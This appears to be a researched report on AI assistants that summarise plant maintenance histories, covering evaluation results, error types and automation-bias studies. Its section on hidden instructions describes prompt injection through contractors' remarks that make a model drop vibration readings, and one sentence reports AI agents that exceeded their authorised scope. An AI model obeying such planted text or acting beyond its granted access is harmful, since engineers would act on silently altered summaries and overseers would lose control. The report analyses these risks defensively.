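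A language model can optionally provide a second reading. If its result matches the value from the rules, confidence in that value goes up. If the results differ, the rules' value usually stays, but its confidence falls by 0.15 and the fact moves towards the front of a review queue that starts with the least certain facts. The model can also fill in some missing values, with a confidence of at most 0.7.

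Raj settled on this arrangement after trying one in which the model could override the rules. The mill often labels repairs of worn parts as "Preventive". The model relied on that label and reclassified 99 real failures as planned work, which removed them from the failure data.

Raj could not publish the mill's records and instead tested the system on 400 invented work orders, which covered 18 machines over a year and included deliberate misspellings, wrong labels and missing causes. The system ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at a low reasoning setting.

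| Accuracy (%) | Model alone | Rules alone | Rules with model as second reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure mode | 55.4 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| Component | 87.2 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Symptom | 53.5 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| Action taken | 92.5 | 93.0 | 95.0 |
| Root cause | 46.9 | 62.3 | not reported |

The root-cause score is one of the better results, although it looks poor. The rules found a cause for 62% of the failures, were right every time, and left the others blank, which is much safer in a maintenance history than guessing.

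Raj also asked 28 questions about the most likely cause of a repeated failure. Plant Memory's first answer was right for 23 of them, but for only 21 when the model could overrule the rules. The most common entry in the raw cause column was right for 15.

Every answer cited work orders, including the five wrong ones. In two of those five, the most common entry in the cause column was "life over" (normal wear), when the true cause was poor lubrication or moisture. Citations let a reviewer check that an answer matches the records, but these two answers would have passed that check because the error was in the records.

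The scores probably overstate the system's performance, as Raj acknowledges. Raj wrote the system's list of abbreviations alongside the program that generated the test, so the test contained little that the rules didn't already cover. The review of facts was also simulated, and no technician has tried the system in a study. Raj thinks a credible test would need 50 to 100 hand-labelled orders from a real plant. The model's low scores come from testing only one model with one prompt, and a stronger model could reverse the ranking, especially on unfamiliar text.

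Plant Memory's larger limitation in the pump case is that it has categories for components, symptoms, causes and actions, but none for approvals, conditions or expiry dates. It could help an engineer find out why bearings keep failing, but its test does not measure whether software can reconstruct why a manager agreed to leave one in service.

### How the cause ranking works

Plant Memory ranks causes by adding up weights. Each past failure counts towards the cause recorded for it. A verified cause counts 1.0, a proposed cause counts its confidence, and a rejected one counts nothing. If a technician has stated what usually goes wrong with the machine, that statement adds 2.0 once somebody has verified it, or 1.2 before then. The software then divides each cause's total by the total for all causes:

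share of a cause = weight of that cause ÷ weight of all causes

Suppose an elevator has had three bearing failures. Misalignment is the verified cause in one work order (confidence 1.0) and a proposed cause in another (0.75). The third order records poor lubrication, with a confidence of 0.95, which Plant Memory gives to a value from a structured column. The 0.75 is illustrative, since Raj gives that figure for components, not causes.

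| Evidence | Misalignment | Lubrication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three work orders | 1.75 ÷ 2.70 = 65% | 0.95 ÷ 2.70 = 35% |
| With a verified technician statement for lubrication | 1.75 ÷ 4.70 = 37% | 2.95 ÷ 4.70 = 63% |
| With the same statement, unverified | 1.75 ÷ 3.90 = 45% | 2.15 ÷ 3.90 = 55% |

One verified statement reverses the ranking, which is defensible because an experienced technician's account may be more reliable than three hurried work orders. But the percentages are shares of weights that Raj chose, so 65% does not mean that misalignment is the cause in 65 cases out of 100. The formula also has no term for age, so a verified failure from ten years ago counts as much as one from last month.

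Plant Memory labels a cause "high" if its share is at least 50%, so lubrication would get that label in both of the lower rows. If a machine has fewer than three explained failures, the software flags the evidence as sparse and adds failures of similar machines at half weight. The elevator in the example has exactly three, so the software does not flag its evidence.

An engineer who sees only "lubrication, 63%" cannot tell that the result depends on one person's opinion. Plant Memory returns the supporting orders and technician statements with each ranking. An assistant that uses the ranking should display them too.

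### Read-only access and proposals

An assistant that summarises history needs only a copy of the maintenance records, read through an account with no permission to change the originals and no passwords for control equipment. This fits official advice to keep business systems separate from control networks. The copy should show the date it was made, because even one from the previous night would have been too old for the crew on Piper Alpha.

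A developer could instead give the assistant full access and a written instruction never to alter a work order. But OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that some of their AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope, so an instruction is much weaker protection than an account that lacks permission to alter work orders.

The IBM system writes and runs a new program for each request. This makes it flexible, but the program can alter anything its account can alter, and it is less dependable than a fixed function. On 36 requests about chillers, without retries, the system completed 72% with one model and 56% with another, and many of the failures were programming errors. Those models are now old, and newer ones write much better code, but their programs could still alter the original data, so the case for running them only on a copy is the same.

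Plant Memory gives AI assistants thirteen fixed functions. Twelve only read data, such as a machine's history or the original lines of an order. The thirteenth records a technician's answer as a proposed fact, which a person can later verify or reject. Similarly, if an assistant for the pump found that EV-212 and D-131 belonged together, it could propose the link, and an engineer would decide whether to add it to the file.

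Proposals are safer than direct changes, but they can still do harm. Raj's formula gives an unverified technician statement a weight of 1.2, more than a verified work order. In the elevator example, a mistaken answer from an AI agent could therefore raise lubrication from 35% to 55% before anybody reviewed it. A simple fix would be to give proposals no weight until a person accepts them. The system would lose some useful early information, which seems acceptable in a power station.

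Plant Memory would need other changes before a power station could use it. It is a single-user application that does not check who is logged in, so the reviewer's name beside a verified fact is weak evidence of who reviewed it. It also lets a reviewer verify many facts at once, provided the confidence for each fact is above a threshold. This saves time, but a fact may then be marked "verified" only because somebody approved the batch it was in.

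### Instructions hidden in the records

Maintenance records contain text from many people, including contractors, and the assistant passes that text to a language model together with its own instructions. This makes prompt injection possible. For example, somebody could write a remark telling the model to leave out all vibration readings for pump 2B, and the model might leave them out.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompt injection is hard to prevent. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types a database command into a web form. Developers can stop the older attack completely because a database can separate commands from data. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything it has received, and nothing inside it firmly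 separates the developer's instructions from a contractor's remark. He argues that developers may never fully solve the problem and should plan for some attacks to succeed.

Marking the retrieved records as data makes an attack less likely to work. Blocking suspicious phrases is a poor defence because an attacker can always reword the instruction. It could also block ordinary maintenance notes, such as "disregard previous readings, sensor faulty". Even without an attacker, a model could mistake that note about one sensor for an instruction about the whole summary.

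David C puts more trust in limits that don't depend on the model. He recommends giving a model that reads somebody's text no more privileges than that person has. A contractor may be able to report a fault but not approve a deferral, so an assistant that reads contractors' remarks should not be able to approve one either. By the same logic, it should not be able to send email or open web pages, since a hidden instruction could cause it to pass records to an outsider through either.

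Read-only access does not protect the summary itself. An instruction in a contractor's remark could make the assistant leave out the fact that readings are missing, which could change the engineer's decision without altering any record. One protection is to have ordinary software produce part of the display. If a program lists every record for the pump by date and counts the expected and actual readings, text in a remark cannot delete a row from that list. The engineer would then see the eight missing months beside the model's summary, even if the summary omitted them.

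Plant Memory only partly provides this protection. Its functions return facts with their status and evidence, but it relies on written instructions to make the connected assistant cite the orders and describe proposed facts as unverified. The assistant could ignore those instructions, or a hidden instruction could override them. Displaying the status directly from the database would avoid the problem.

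Operators also need a log of what the model received, what it wrote and which functions it called. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed function calls may be an early sign of one. If an assistant with no write access tried to change a work order, the call would fail and appear in the log.

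## Tests of AI systems on maintenance records

In published tests on maintenance records, AI systems rarely make statements that the evidence they are given doesn't support. Much less is known about what they leave out, although omissions made the short answer about pump 2B misleading. None of the maintenance tests described here required a system to reconstruct a past decision with its reasons and conditions, so they are all indirect evidence.

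### What a test has to count

A summary of old decisions can go wrong in at least five ways. The examples below concern pump 2B, where the plant deferred a bearing replacement in February 2024 and again that October.

| Error | Example | Why it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented | "An engineer inspected the bearing in September 2024." | No record mentions an inspection |
| Omitted | The summary does not mention that the vibration readings stop in June 2024 | The evaluation required a reading every month |
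| Outdated | "The deferral expires on 31 October 2024." | The plant extended it by a year |
| Misattributed | "The maintenance manager approved the extension." | The acting maintenance manager signed it |
| Wrongly merged | "D-131 lets the pump run until October 2025 if somebody reads the vibration monthly." | The date comes from D-131, but the condition comes from an evaluation that covered the pump only until October 2024 |

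A checker can easily miss a wrongly merged statement. The date is in D-131 and the monthly readings are in the evaluation, so both halves of the sentence have a source. But no record supports the connection between them, and the connection would suggest to the engineer that somebody had considered another year of running on those terms.

Tests should count consequential errors separately, because the same error can be serious in one case and minor in another. For example, naming the wrong manager matters a great deal if the acting manager had no authority to sign, but hardly at all otherwise.

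Invented claims in a summary are fairly easy to count. A checker looks for a record that supports each sentence, so a ten-sentence summary needs ten checks. Omissions are harder to count because someone has to read the whole file, including records the assistant never retrieved. Even a good summary leaves out nearly everything in the file, so that person must also decide which of the missing facts the engineer needed.

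Two ratios separate these problems:

share supported = supported statements in the summary ÷ all statements in the summary

share covered = important facts in the summary ÷ all important facts in the file

Suppose an engineer reads the pump's file and lists ten facts that bear on the deferral, such as the missing spare bearing, the vibration limit and the lack of a new evaluation. The short answer, "deferral approved (D-131)", contains one of them. Its share supported is 100% and its share covered is 10%. Another engineer might list seven facts or fourteen, which would change the share covered even though the summary stayed the same.

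Medical researchers have had the same difficulty. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which deals with instructions for patients leaving hospital, defines an omission as missing information that was both clinically salient and necessary for safe care, and somebody has to judge both. The researchers found it hard to label errors reliably, so they gave examples of omissions and invented information but no rates.

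Fixing the list of important facts in advance makes judgements of the summaries more consistent. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* did this for newborn babies in intensive care. It counted an omission when the full chart contained evidence for a field on the list but the summary didn't report it. A maintenance test could do the same with fields for the reason, the approver, the conditions and the expiry date. But a fixed list won't cover every problem, such as a log entry that may refer to the wrong pump. Clinicians shaped the list in the newborn study but didn't judge the summaries, which a language model scored.

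### IBM's Condition Insight

Condition Insight, which IBM's researchers described in March 2026, is part of the company's Maximo maintenance management system. It explains the condition of equipment and recommends maintenance, which is more than a history assistant should do. It is still useful evidence because IBM has deployed it on real records for about 1,500 assets in 16 classes at 14 sites.

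When an engineer selects an asset, ordinary software first assembles an evidence packet. This contains the asset's age and manufacturer, its work orders, alerts, health scores and known ways of failing, and a summary of its meter readings. A language model then uses the packet to produce an overall condition label with an explanation, up to seven insights, up to seven recommendations and a confidence rating. Software checks the condition label against fixed rules. The system doesn't act on the equipment.

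The model never receives the raw meter readings, so the fixed calculations determine what it can know about them. For a gauge that measures something like temperature, the software works out how unusual each reading is:

z = (reading − average reading) ÷ standard deviation

A z-score test flags a reading if z is far enough from zero. It gives the same result every time, which is an advantage over asking a language model to look for oddities. But it works badly with few readings. Pump 2B's four vibration readings were 5.9, 6.0, 6.2 and 6.4, with an average of 6.125 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so the last reading has a z of about 1.2. Engineers often set the threshold at 2 or 3, but z can't exceed 1.5 with four readings, whatever their values.

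The software also looks for abrupt jumps, but the vibration rose slowly. None of the published calculations for gauges checks whether an expected reading is missing. A plant could set up an alert for missing readings, and the packet would then include that alert. Without it, the model would have no direct evidence that a reading was missing, which is the most important fact about the pump.

IBM's researchers had two other language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, judge the system's output against the packet. In their results table, between 0.2% and 0.7% of the system's statements were unsupported. The condition label matched the fixed rules for about 90% of assets, compared with about 70% when the model received a bare prompt.

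Some values in the researchers' text differ from those in the table. One unsupported share is 0.8% in the text and 0.2% in the table, and one rule agreement is 91% in the text and 89% in the table. The difference in rule agreement is trivial, but the difference in unsupported share could matter at scale. With 1,500 assets and 14 statements each, about 170 statements would be unsupported at the higher rate and about 40 at the lower. Both rates are low, though, and what the measures count matters more than this discrepancy.

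| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported claims | Statements with the lowest of three scores for factual support | Partly supported statements, and errors already in the packet |
| Contradictions | Outputs that conflict with themselves | Conflicts between records that the output does not mention |
| Specificity | Statements that refer to particular parts, failures or records | Whether those details matter |
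| Completeness | The number of insights and recommendations, with full marks for seven | Important facts that are not among them |
| Condition agreement | Assets whose label matches the fixed rules | Whether the rules are right |

The unsupported rate excludes statements that the judge found partly supported. For pump 2B, such a statement might be "the plant deferred the job because it had no spare bearing, and it is still waiting for one". The records support the first half but don't show whether the second is true. The statement would probably get the middle score, so the rate would exclude it even though an engineer could easily act on the second half.

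The judges also treated the packet as true. If a work order was missing from it, or a technician had entered the wrong cause, a statement that repeated the error counted as supported. Plant Memory had the same problem in Raj's test on invented work orders. Using language models as judges may make the problem worse, since a judge can misread an abbreviation in the same way as the model that wrote the summary.

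Completeness is the least informative measure for a history assistant because the score depends on the number of items, not on what is missing. Seven minor insights get full marks, while a single sentence about a serious fault gets the lowest score, even though the judges are told that fewer items are not automatically an error.

The improvement in condition agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because the bare prompt left out the rules for choosing a label. Even with the rules, the model departed from them for about one asset in ten. Software that can check the label could assign it, leaving the model only to explain it. The comparison does not show the value of the evidence packet either, because the model received the packet with both prompts.

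In *Neuro-Symbolic Causal Chain Extraction from Industrial Maintenance Narratives with Hard Constraint Enforcement*, Mohammed (2026) tested his system for extracting chains of cause and effect from maintenance reports, measuring rule-following and coverage separately. The system's output obeyed every rule in the test, but it found only 80% of the items it should have extracted.

IBM's researchers claim to cut the time spent per asset from 20–30 minutes to 15–30 seconds. This estimate comes from discussions with practitioners and excludes the time needed to check the result. If an engineer spent ten minutes opening the underlying work orders, the saving would fall to about 10–20 minutes, which would still be worthwhile. If she had to read the whole file to look for omissions, there might be no saving.

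Condition Insight may not remain purely advisory. In announcing it, IBM promises that its AI features will "soon" create or update work orders automatically, with minimal user intervention. The tests measured the quality of text that a person would read before acting, so they provide little support for automating work orders.

### Reading a condition or recognising it

An assistant may need to judge whether equipment met a condition in an old record, as well as quote the condition. This is harder for language models than their fluent explanations suggest. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 6,690 multiple-choice questions, based on 118 rules that engineers had written for 16 types of equipment, mostly air-handling units, chillers and boilers in large buildings. A typical question describes sensor conditions, such as a temperature above a limit for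 two hours, and the model chooses the maintenance action that fits them.

The best of 29 models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 73.6% across the equipment types. With ten options instead of four, its average fell to 59.8%, and it scored below 35% on pumps.

The researchers then reversed the comparisons in the rules, so that "above" became "below", and added the option "none of the above", which was now correct because the rules no longer supported the original actions. Opus 4.6 still chose the original action 63% of the time. None of the eight models tested this way chose the correct answer for more than 24% of the questions.

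Some of those choices may have been more sensible than the scoring allows. A technician might well inspect the same valve whether the temperature was too high or too low. The researchers checked the reversed questions by hand, which should have removed the worst cases, but an action that a rule doesn't support can still be reasonable to try. Even so, 63% is hard to explain unless the model often matched the general form of a rule and gave too little weight to its direction.

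That would be dangerous in a maintenance history, where some readings are bad when high, such as a bearing's vibration, and others when low, such as the resistance of a cable's insulation. A model that relied on the familiar form of such limits could describe a failing cable as acceptable while citing the correct test result.

Wording affected the answers too. When the researchers rewrote the symbolic conditions as ordinary prose, accuracy fell by an average of 4.2 points across 17 models. In another test, they changed the wording and the order of the options but kept the meaning, and no model answered more than 51.5% of the questions correctly in both versions. Engineering evaluations are mostly prose, and their wording varies from writer to writer.

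Each additional arithmetic or comparison operation in a question cut Opus 4.6's odds of answering correctly by 47%, which is another reason to leave comparisons of dates and readings to ordinary software. Longer logical conditions, however, made correct answers more likely.

Nine practitioners who tried a sample of the questions averaged 45%. The leading models correctly answered 10 of the 12 questions that none of the practitioners got right. These results don't show that the models are better at maintenance, because the questions test whether somebody can pick the action that a particular set of rules lists, while a practitioner at work can look at the equipment or ask a colleague.

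The number of questions also makes the results look more precise than they are. The 5,180 questions that ask for a fitting action come from the same 118 rules, or about 44 questions per rule, and a model that gets one question about a rule right tends to get the others right. De Silva and colleagues measured this correlation at 0.896. The usual correction is:

effective sample = questions ÷ (1 + (questions per rule − 1) × correlation)

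Dividing 5,180 by 39.4 gives about 130 independent questions. On that basis, the differences between the four leading models could easily be due to chance. A plant that wrote hundreds of test questions about a few pumps would have the same problem.

Newer models may do better than these, but an upgrade doesn't guarantee it. Although newer models generally scored higher than older ones from the same family, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored almost six points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released a year earlier.

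### An answer key written by a model

DiagnosticIQ had engineers' rules to mark answers against, but old log entries usually have no agreed answers. *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models for Labelling Wind Turbine Maintenance* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on just over 400 entries from wind-turbine logs. The models labelled each entry with the kind of problem and the kind of work.

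The researchers used GPT-5's labels as the answer key, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-5, not accuracy. The F1 score combines the share of a model's labels that match the key with the share of the key's labels that the model found, and a score of 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o3 agreed most with GPT-5, scoring 0.89 for the kind of problem and 0.77 for the kind of work. The four small open models averaged between 0.62 and 0.64.

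Using GPT-5's labels as the answer key was an odd choice, at least by one of the researchers' own measures. They calculated how often each model agreed with the label that most models chose. GPT-5 did so 80% of the time, less often than every other model except Mistral 7B (76%), while GPT-5 mini did so 91% of the time. GPT-5 may have been right when it disagreed with the majority, since several of the other models were much weaker. But when GPT-5 was wrong, models that gave the correct label lost marks.

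Human labels wouldn't necessarily have settled the matter. Malyi and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which two expert organisations independently labelled the same wind-turbine data and produced failure rates that differed by more than 300% for some subsystems. A plant testing an assistant should therefore measure how far its own engineers agree before treating any one engineer's answers as correct.

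All the models agreed with GPT-5 less often about the kind of work done than about the kind of problem. The kind of work is often more important in a summary of maintenance history. Technicians' descriptions can leave it unclear whether a part was inspected, repaired or replaced. If the assistant reports that a bearing was replaced when it was only inspected, an engineer may think it is several years newer than it is.

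Some models' confidence ratings were more useful than others'. Labels that o3 marked as high-confidence scored 0.91 against the key, compared with 0.50 for its low-confidence labels, so a reviewer could use its ratings to find the doubtful entries. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, scored only 0.64 on its high-confidence labels. A display that presented both models' ratings in the same way would mislead engineers using Phi-4.

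The entries were also better than those in a typical archive, because the researchers removed near-duplicates and kept the informative ones. Many real entries contain too little information for anyone to classify. Malyi and colleagues recommend that a person confirm the labels, which seems right, but this doesn't address how reliably people notice a plausible but wrong label.

### What medical summaries add

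Doctors, like engineers, need short summaries of long records written by many people, and medical researchers have examined the errors in AI summaries in some detail. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries of patients' charts. The comments were mostly positive. When the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information.

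Omissions were probably even more common than those comments suggest, because physicians can report a missing fact only if they already know it or find it in the chart. Inventions could still be serious, as when one summary called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" although it was recorded as "moderate". A similar error in an oil sample's category could change an engineer's decision about a transformer.

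*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (2026) covers phone calls about heart-attack patients. Reviewers again described more omissions than misreported facts, although they often praised the model for leaving out unimportant parts of the conversation. Several times, the model reported that a medicine had been given when the doctor had said only that it was being considered or was ready to give. Two of the 31 summaries put events in the wrong order.

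Maintenance records can cause the same confusion between plans and completed work. The order for pump 2B is titled "Repl DE brg", but nobody has replaced the bearing. An assistant that read the title as a record of completed work could tell the engineer that the pump has a new bearing.

Invented details were much more prominent in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025). Reviewers found 10 inaccuracies, including two cases where the model presented an interim plan as the final one, and at least 33 inventions. The model filled in redacted words from the notes in 15 of these, made up details of follow-up care in 11, and made up advice on when to return to hospital in 7.

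This may be because emergency summaries normally include follow-up care and advice on when to return, so a model may supply them when the notes don't. A maintenance summary with a heading for "reason for extension" would create the same risk for D-131, whose form contains only "see D-076". The assistant needs to be able to leave a heading empty, and a test should include records for which an empty heading is the right answer.

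People also make mistakes in summaries. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care* (2025) found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. In 25 of 70 cases, reviewers rated the AI's summary higher, partly because it left out fewer important details. A fair test of a maintenance assistant would also include summaries that engineers wrote from the same files, ideally in the time they normally have.

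Reviewers classed only one of the AI's 11 inaccuracies as a hallucination, but it is the most relevant error in any of these medical studies. The AI wrote that a doctor had increased the dose of a diabetes medicine because the patient's condition was getting worse. The doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the lower dose, and the blood test that would have shown whether the condition was worse hadn't been done yet. Engineers consult a maintenance history largely to learn why somebody made a decision, and they might discover that a plausible reason is false only by opening the original record.

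The medical error rates are a poor guide to the rates in maintenance. In the phone-call study, the model summarised a single conversation, whereas a maintenance assistant must first find the right records among thousands, and its summary will omit anything it fails to retrieve. Language models' training text also contains many medical terms but few of a plant's own abbreviations. Both differences suggest that omissions would be more frequent in maintenance. However, maintenance systems store many important facts, such as expiry dates and meter readings, in dated fields, so ordinary software could list them and prevent some of the omissions that doctors found.

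## Experiments on whether people catch an assistant's errors

An error in a summary does harm only if the engineer believes it. In experiments, qualified people often accept wrong advice from software, sometimes after reaching the right answer themselves. Training people in AI and giving them links to sources have not reliably prevented this. Most of the recent evidence comes from medicine, so plant operators can use it to identify risks but not to estimate how often their own engineers would be misled.

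### Two forms of automation bias

Suppose the summary for pump 2B gave the vibration limit as 9.1 mm/s instead of 7.1. An engineer who kept the pump running at 8 mm/s because of that number would be acting on a wrong output, which researchers call an error of commission. If the summary instead left out the eight months without readings, and she extended the deferral without asking about them, she would be making an error of omission. Both are automation bias, and the second is probably harder for her to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

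Experiments of this kind come from research on pilots and other people who monitor automated systems. In an early one, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, one group did a set of tasks with an automated aid that was right 88% of the time, and another group did the same tasks without it. The group with the aid responded correctly to 88.67% of events, and the group without it to 83.68%. But on six events where the aid failed, the group with the aid was right only 65% of the time, compared with 97% for the group without it.

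So the aid helped on average, but it also led people to make mistakes that almost nobody made without it. People with the aid were almost exactly as accurate as the aid itself, which suggests their own judgement added little.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared two ways an automated aid can fail in a simulated process-control task. Participants first got used to an aid that was always right. Then, without warning, it either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. An incomplete summary seems closer to wrong advice. If the assistant crashes, the engineer knows she has to read the file herself, whereas a summary that doesn't mention the missing readings looks finished.

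### Experiments in maintenance and nuclear power

No published experiment appears to have tested whether engineers notice errors in AI summaries of maintenance history. In the closest maintenance study, *Evaluating Technicians' Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (2024), students with no relevant experience looked for faults in a model of a machine's sensor circuit rather than for errors in a summary. Fifteen followed a fault tree, which goes through the possible causes in a fixed order, and fifteen used a system that displayed failure probabilities, as an AI might.

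The fault-tree group finished in 477 seconds on average and the other group in 563. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the screens. The other group also replaced seven working parts, compared with three in the fault-tree group, but this could easily be chance. The researchers made up the probabilities themselves and didn't test whether anyone would catch bad advice. They had found no earlier publication on how technicians interact with diagnostic systems in repair work.

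Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied far more realistic participants, licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. They tested the common claim that more automation improves routine performance but makes failures worse, and they considered the existing support for it weak for complex work. That is a good reason not to apply laboratory percentages directly to a power station. However, their crews were carrying out procedures, which is quite different from reading old records.

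Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, concedes that direct evidence on document review in nuclear safety is limited because people have only begun to use AI for it. He thinks such slow work has advantages, since reviewers have time to think, several of them see each case, and they must justify their conclusions in writing. But he also expects a problem with slow work, because over months reviewers may get so used to a reliable tool that they take the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong.

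This is a plausible prediction, but one of Stein's aviation examples suggests that asking engineers wouldn't show whether it is correct. Pilots had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but they did shut one down in the simulator.

Experiments on doctors are the best available substitute for experiments on engineers, since doctors are also qualified and responsible for the decision. However, a medical experiment usually puts the relevant facts on one page, while an engineer may never open some of the systems that hold the facts about a pump. That should make engineers worse at catching errors than the doctors in these trials. But an engineer deciding whether to defer maintenance can often wait a day and take a new reading, which the doctors could not do with a written case.

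### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases.

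Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores average all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If those errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the cases that contained them by about 28 points.

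The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Stein reports a larger study of American clinicians that did have a baseline. Accurate AI raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 points, and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3. Taking the smaller gain, the assistant would still help on average as long as fewer than about one in five of its answers were flawed:

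break-even share = 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) = 20%

This fairly generous margin is a decent argument for using such tools where mistakes do little harm. It is less reassuring for work on a transformer, where one accepted error can outweigh many small improvements.

Checking a draft is closer to what the engineer does with a summary. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-written replies to patients. Four of the replies contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with a given error properly, which implies that only 25% to 35% caught it. Medical Economics adds that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.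 Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 AI-assisted observations. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the researchers counted 12 in which a pathologist made the diagnosis worse by adopting its error. They report this as 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of the AI's errors is the more useful figure for judging what happens when the AI is wrong. Even 10% is low compared with the other trials. One likely reason is that a pathologist can check the AI's answer against the tissue image, whereas an engineer who reads only a summary has nothing to compare it with.

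*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a chatbot that prepared patients' histories for specialists in real consultations. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of specialists who had received these histories from the notes of those who hadn't, and took this as evidence that the specialists weren't just copying the AI. They may be right, but they planted no errors, and accurate histories would also have left the specialists' decisions largely unchanged.

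### Links to the source

An assistant that cites its records seems to encourage users to check its answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested what doctors do with citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw the answer chosen by an assistant called CORA and the passages it cited, and rated whether each passage supported CORA's choice. They could then change their own answer.

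Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, and in 17 of those 23 reversals CORA was wrong. There were 48 decisions in which the physician had started with the right answer and CORA had the wrong one:

| Physician's view of the citations | Kept the right answer |
| --- | --- |
| No passage supports CORA | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one passage supports CORA | 8 of 23 (35%) |

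No passage could really have supported a wrong answer, so the physicians apparently mistook text on the right subject for proof. The numbers are small, but the 95% confidence intervals (79% to 100% and 17% to 53%) are far apart. A bigger problem is that the physicians judged the support themselves. Someone who was already unsure might have rated a passage generously and also given up her answer more easily, in which case the citation didn't cause the change. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would have to assign good and bad citations at random to distinguish these explanations.

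The same thing could easily happen with the wrongly merged statement about pump 2B's second deferral. The statement would have two working links, and an engineer who opened both could reasonably feel that she had checked it.

The assistant should still link to its sources, because without links the engineer couldn't check its statements at all. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This supports linking to the exact words in a record rather than to the whole document. The assistant could also show which part of a statement came from which record.

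Even when people suspect an error, the effort needed to correct it affects whether they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra work. In real use, corrections can also take up the time the tool was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of AI-drafted replies to patients, in which errors and unnecessary details left physicians with more editing.

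Links don't reveal omissions, because they lead only to records that the summary mentions. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a breast surgery team's trial of AI summaries on 62 patients' charts. In that trial, 85% of the ratings for citing sources were high. Completeness was rated worst, with 45% of its ratings negative.

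### Stated uncertainty

An assistant could warn the engineer when its answer is doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such warnings with 72 AI-trained physicians. They received six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. Three language models from different families produced the ratings.

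The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best result for any of the remedies, though the true effect could be quite small. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show which helped.

The traffic light could also work less well on maintenance records. Other models have a fair chance of spotting a medical error planted by researchers, because they were trained on plenty of medical text. But three models given the same incomplete records for pump 2B could not detect that a contractor holds the missing readings, and would probably agree on green.

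A prominent signal can also draw attention away from the information beside it. Ohio State University reports an experiment in which nurses saw an AI's recommendation as a solid red bar. Explanations beside the bar had very little influence on how concerned the nurses were, because they responded to the bar. An engineer might similarly stop reading when she sees a green light next to a summary. Stating the specific doubt, such as "no readings found after June 2024", would be safer because she would at least know what to look for.

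### Forming a view first

Another proposal is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and both *Trusting the Tool* and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cite experiments in which it reduced over-reliance.

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer clearly has limits. Every physician in Chanda's study answered first, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers when CORA disagreed. The order may also matter less than supporters of answering first hope. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial, published the same year by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

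Maintenance history poses a more basic difficulty, because an engineer can't form a view on what the records contain until somebody has read them, whereas a doctor can form one from the case in front of her. If the engineer has to read all the records first, she doesn't need a summary.

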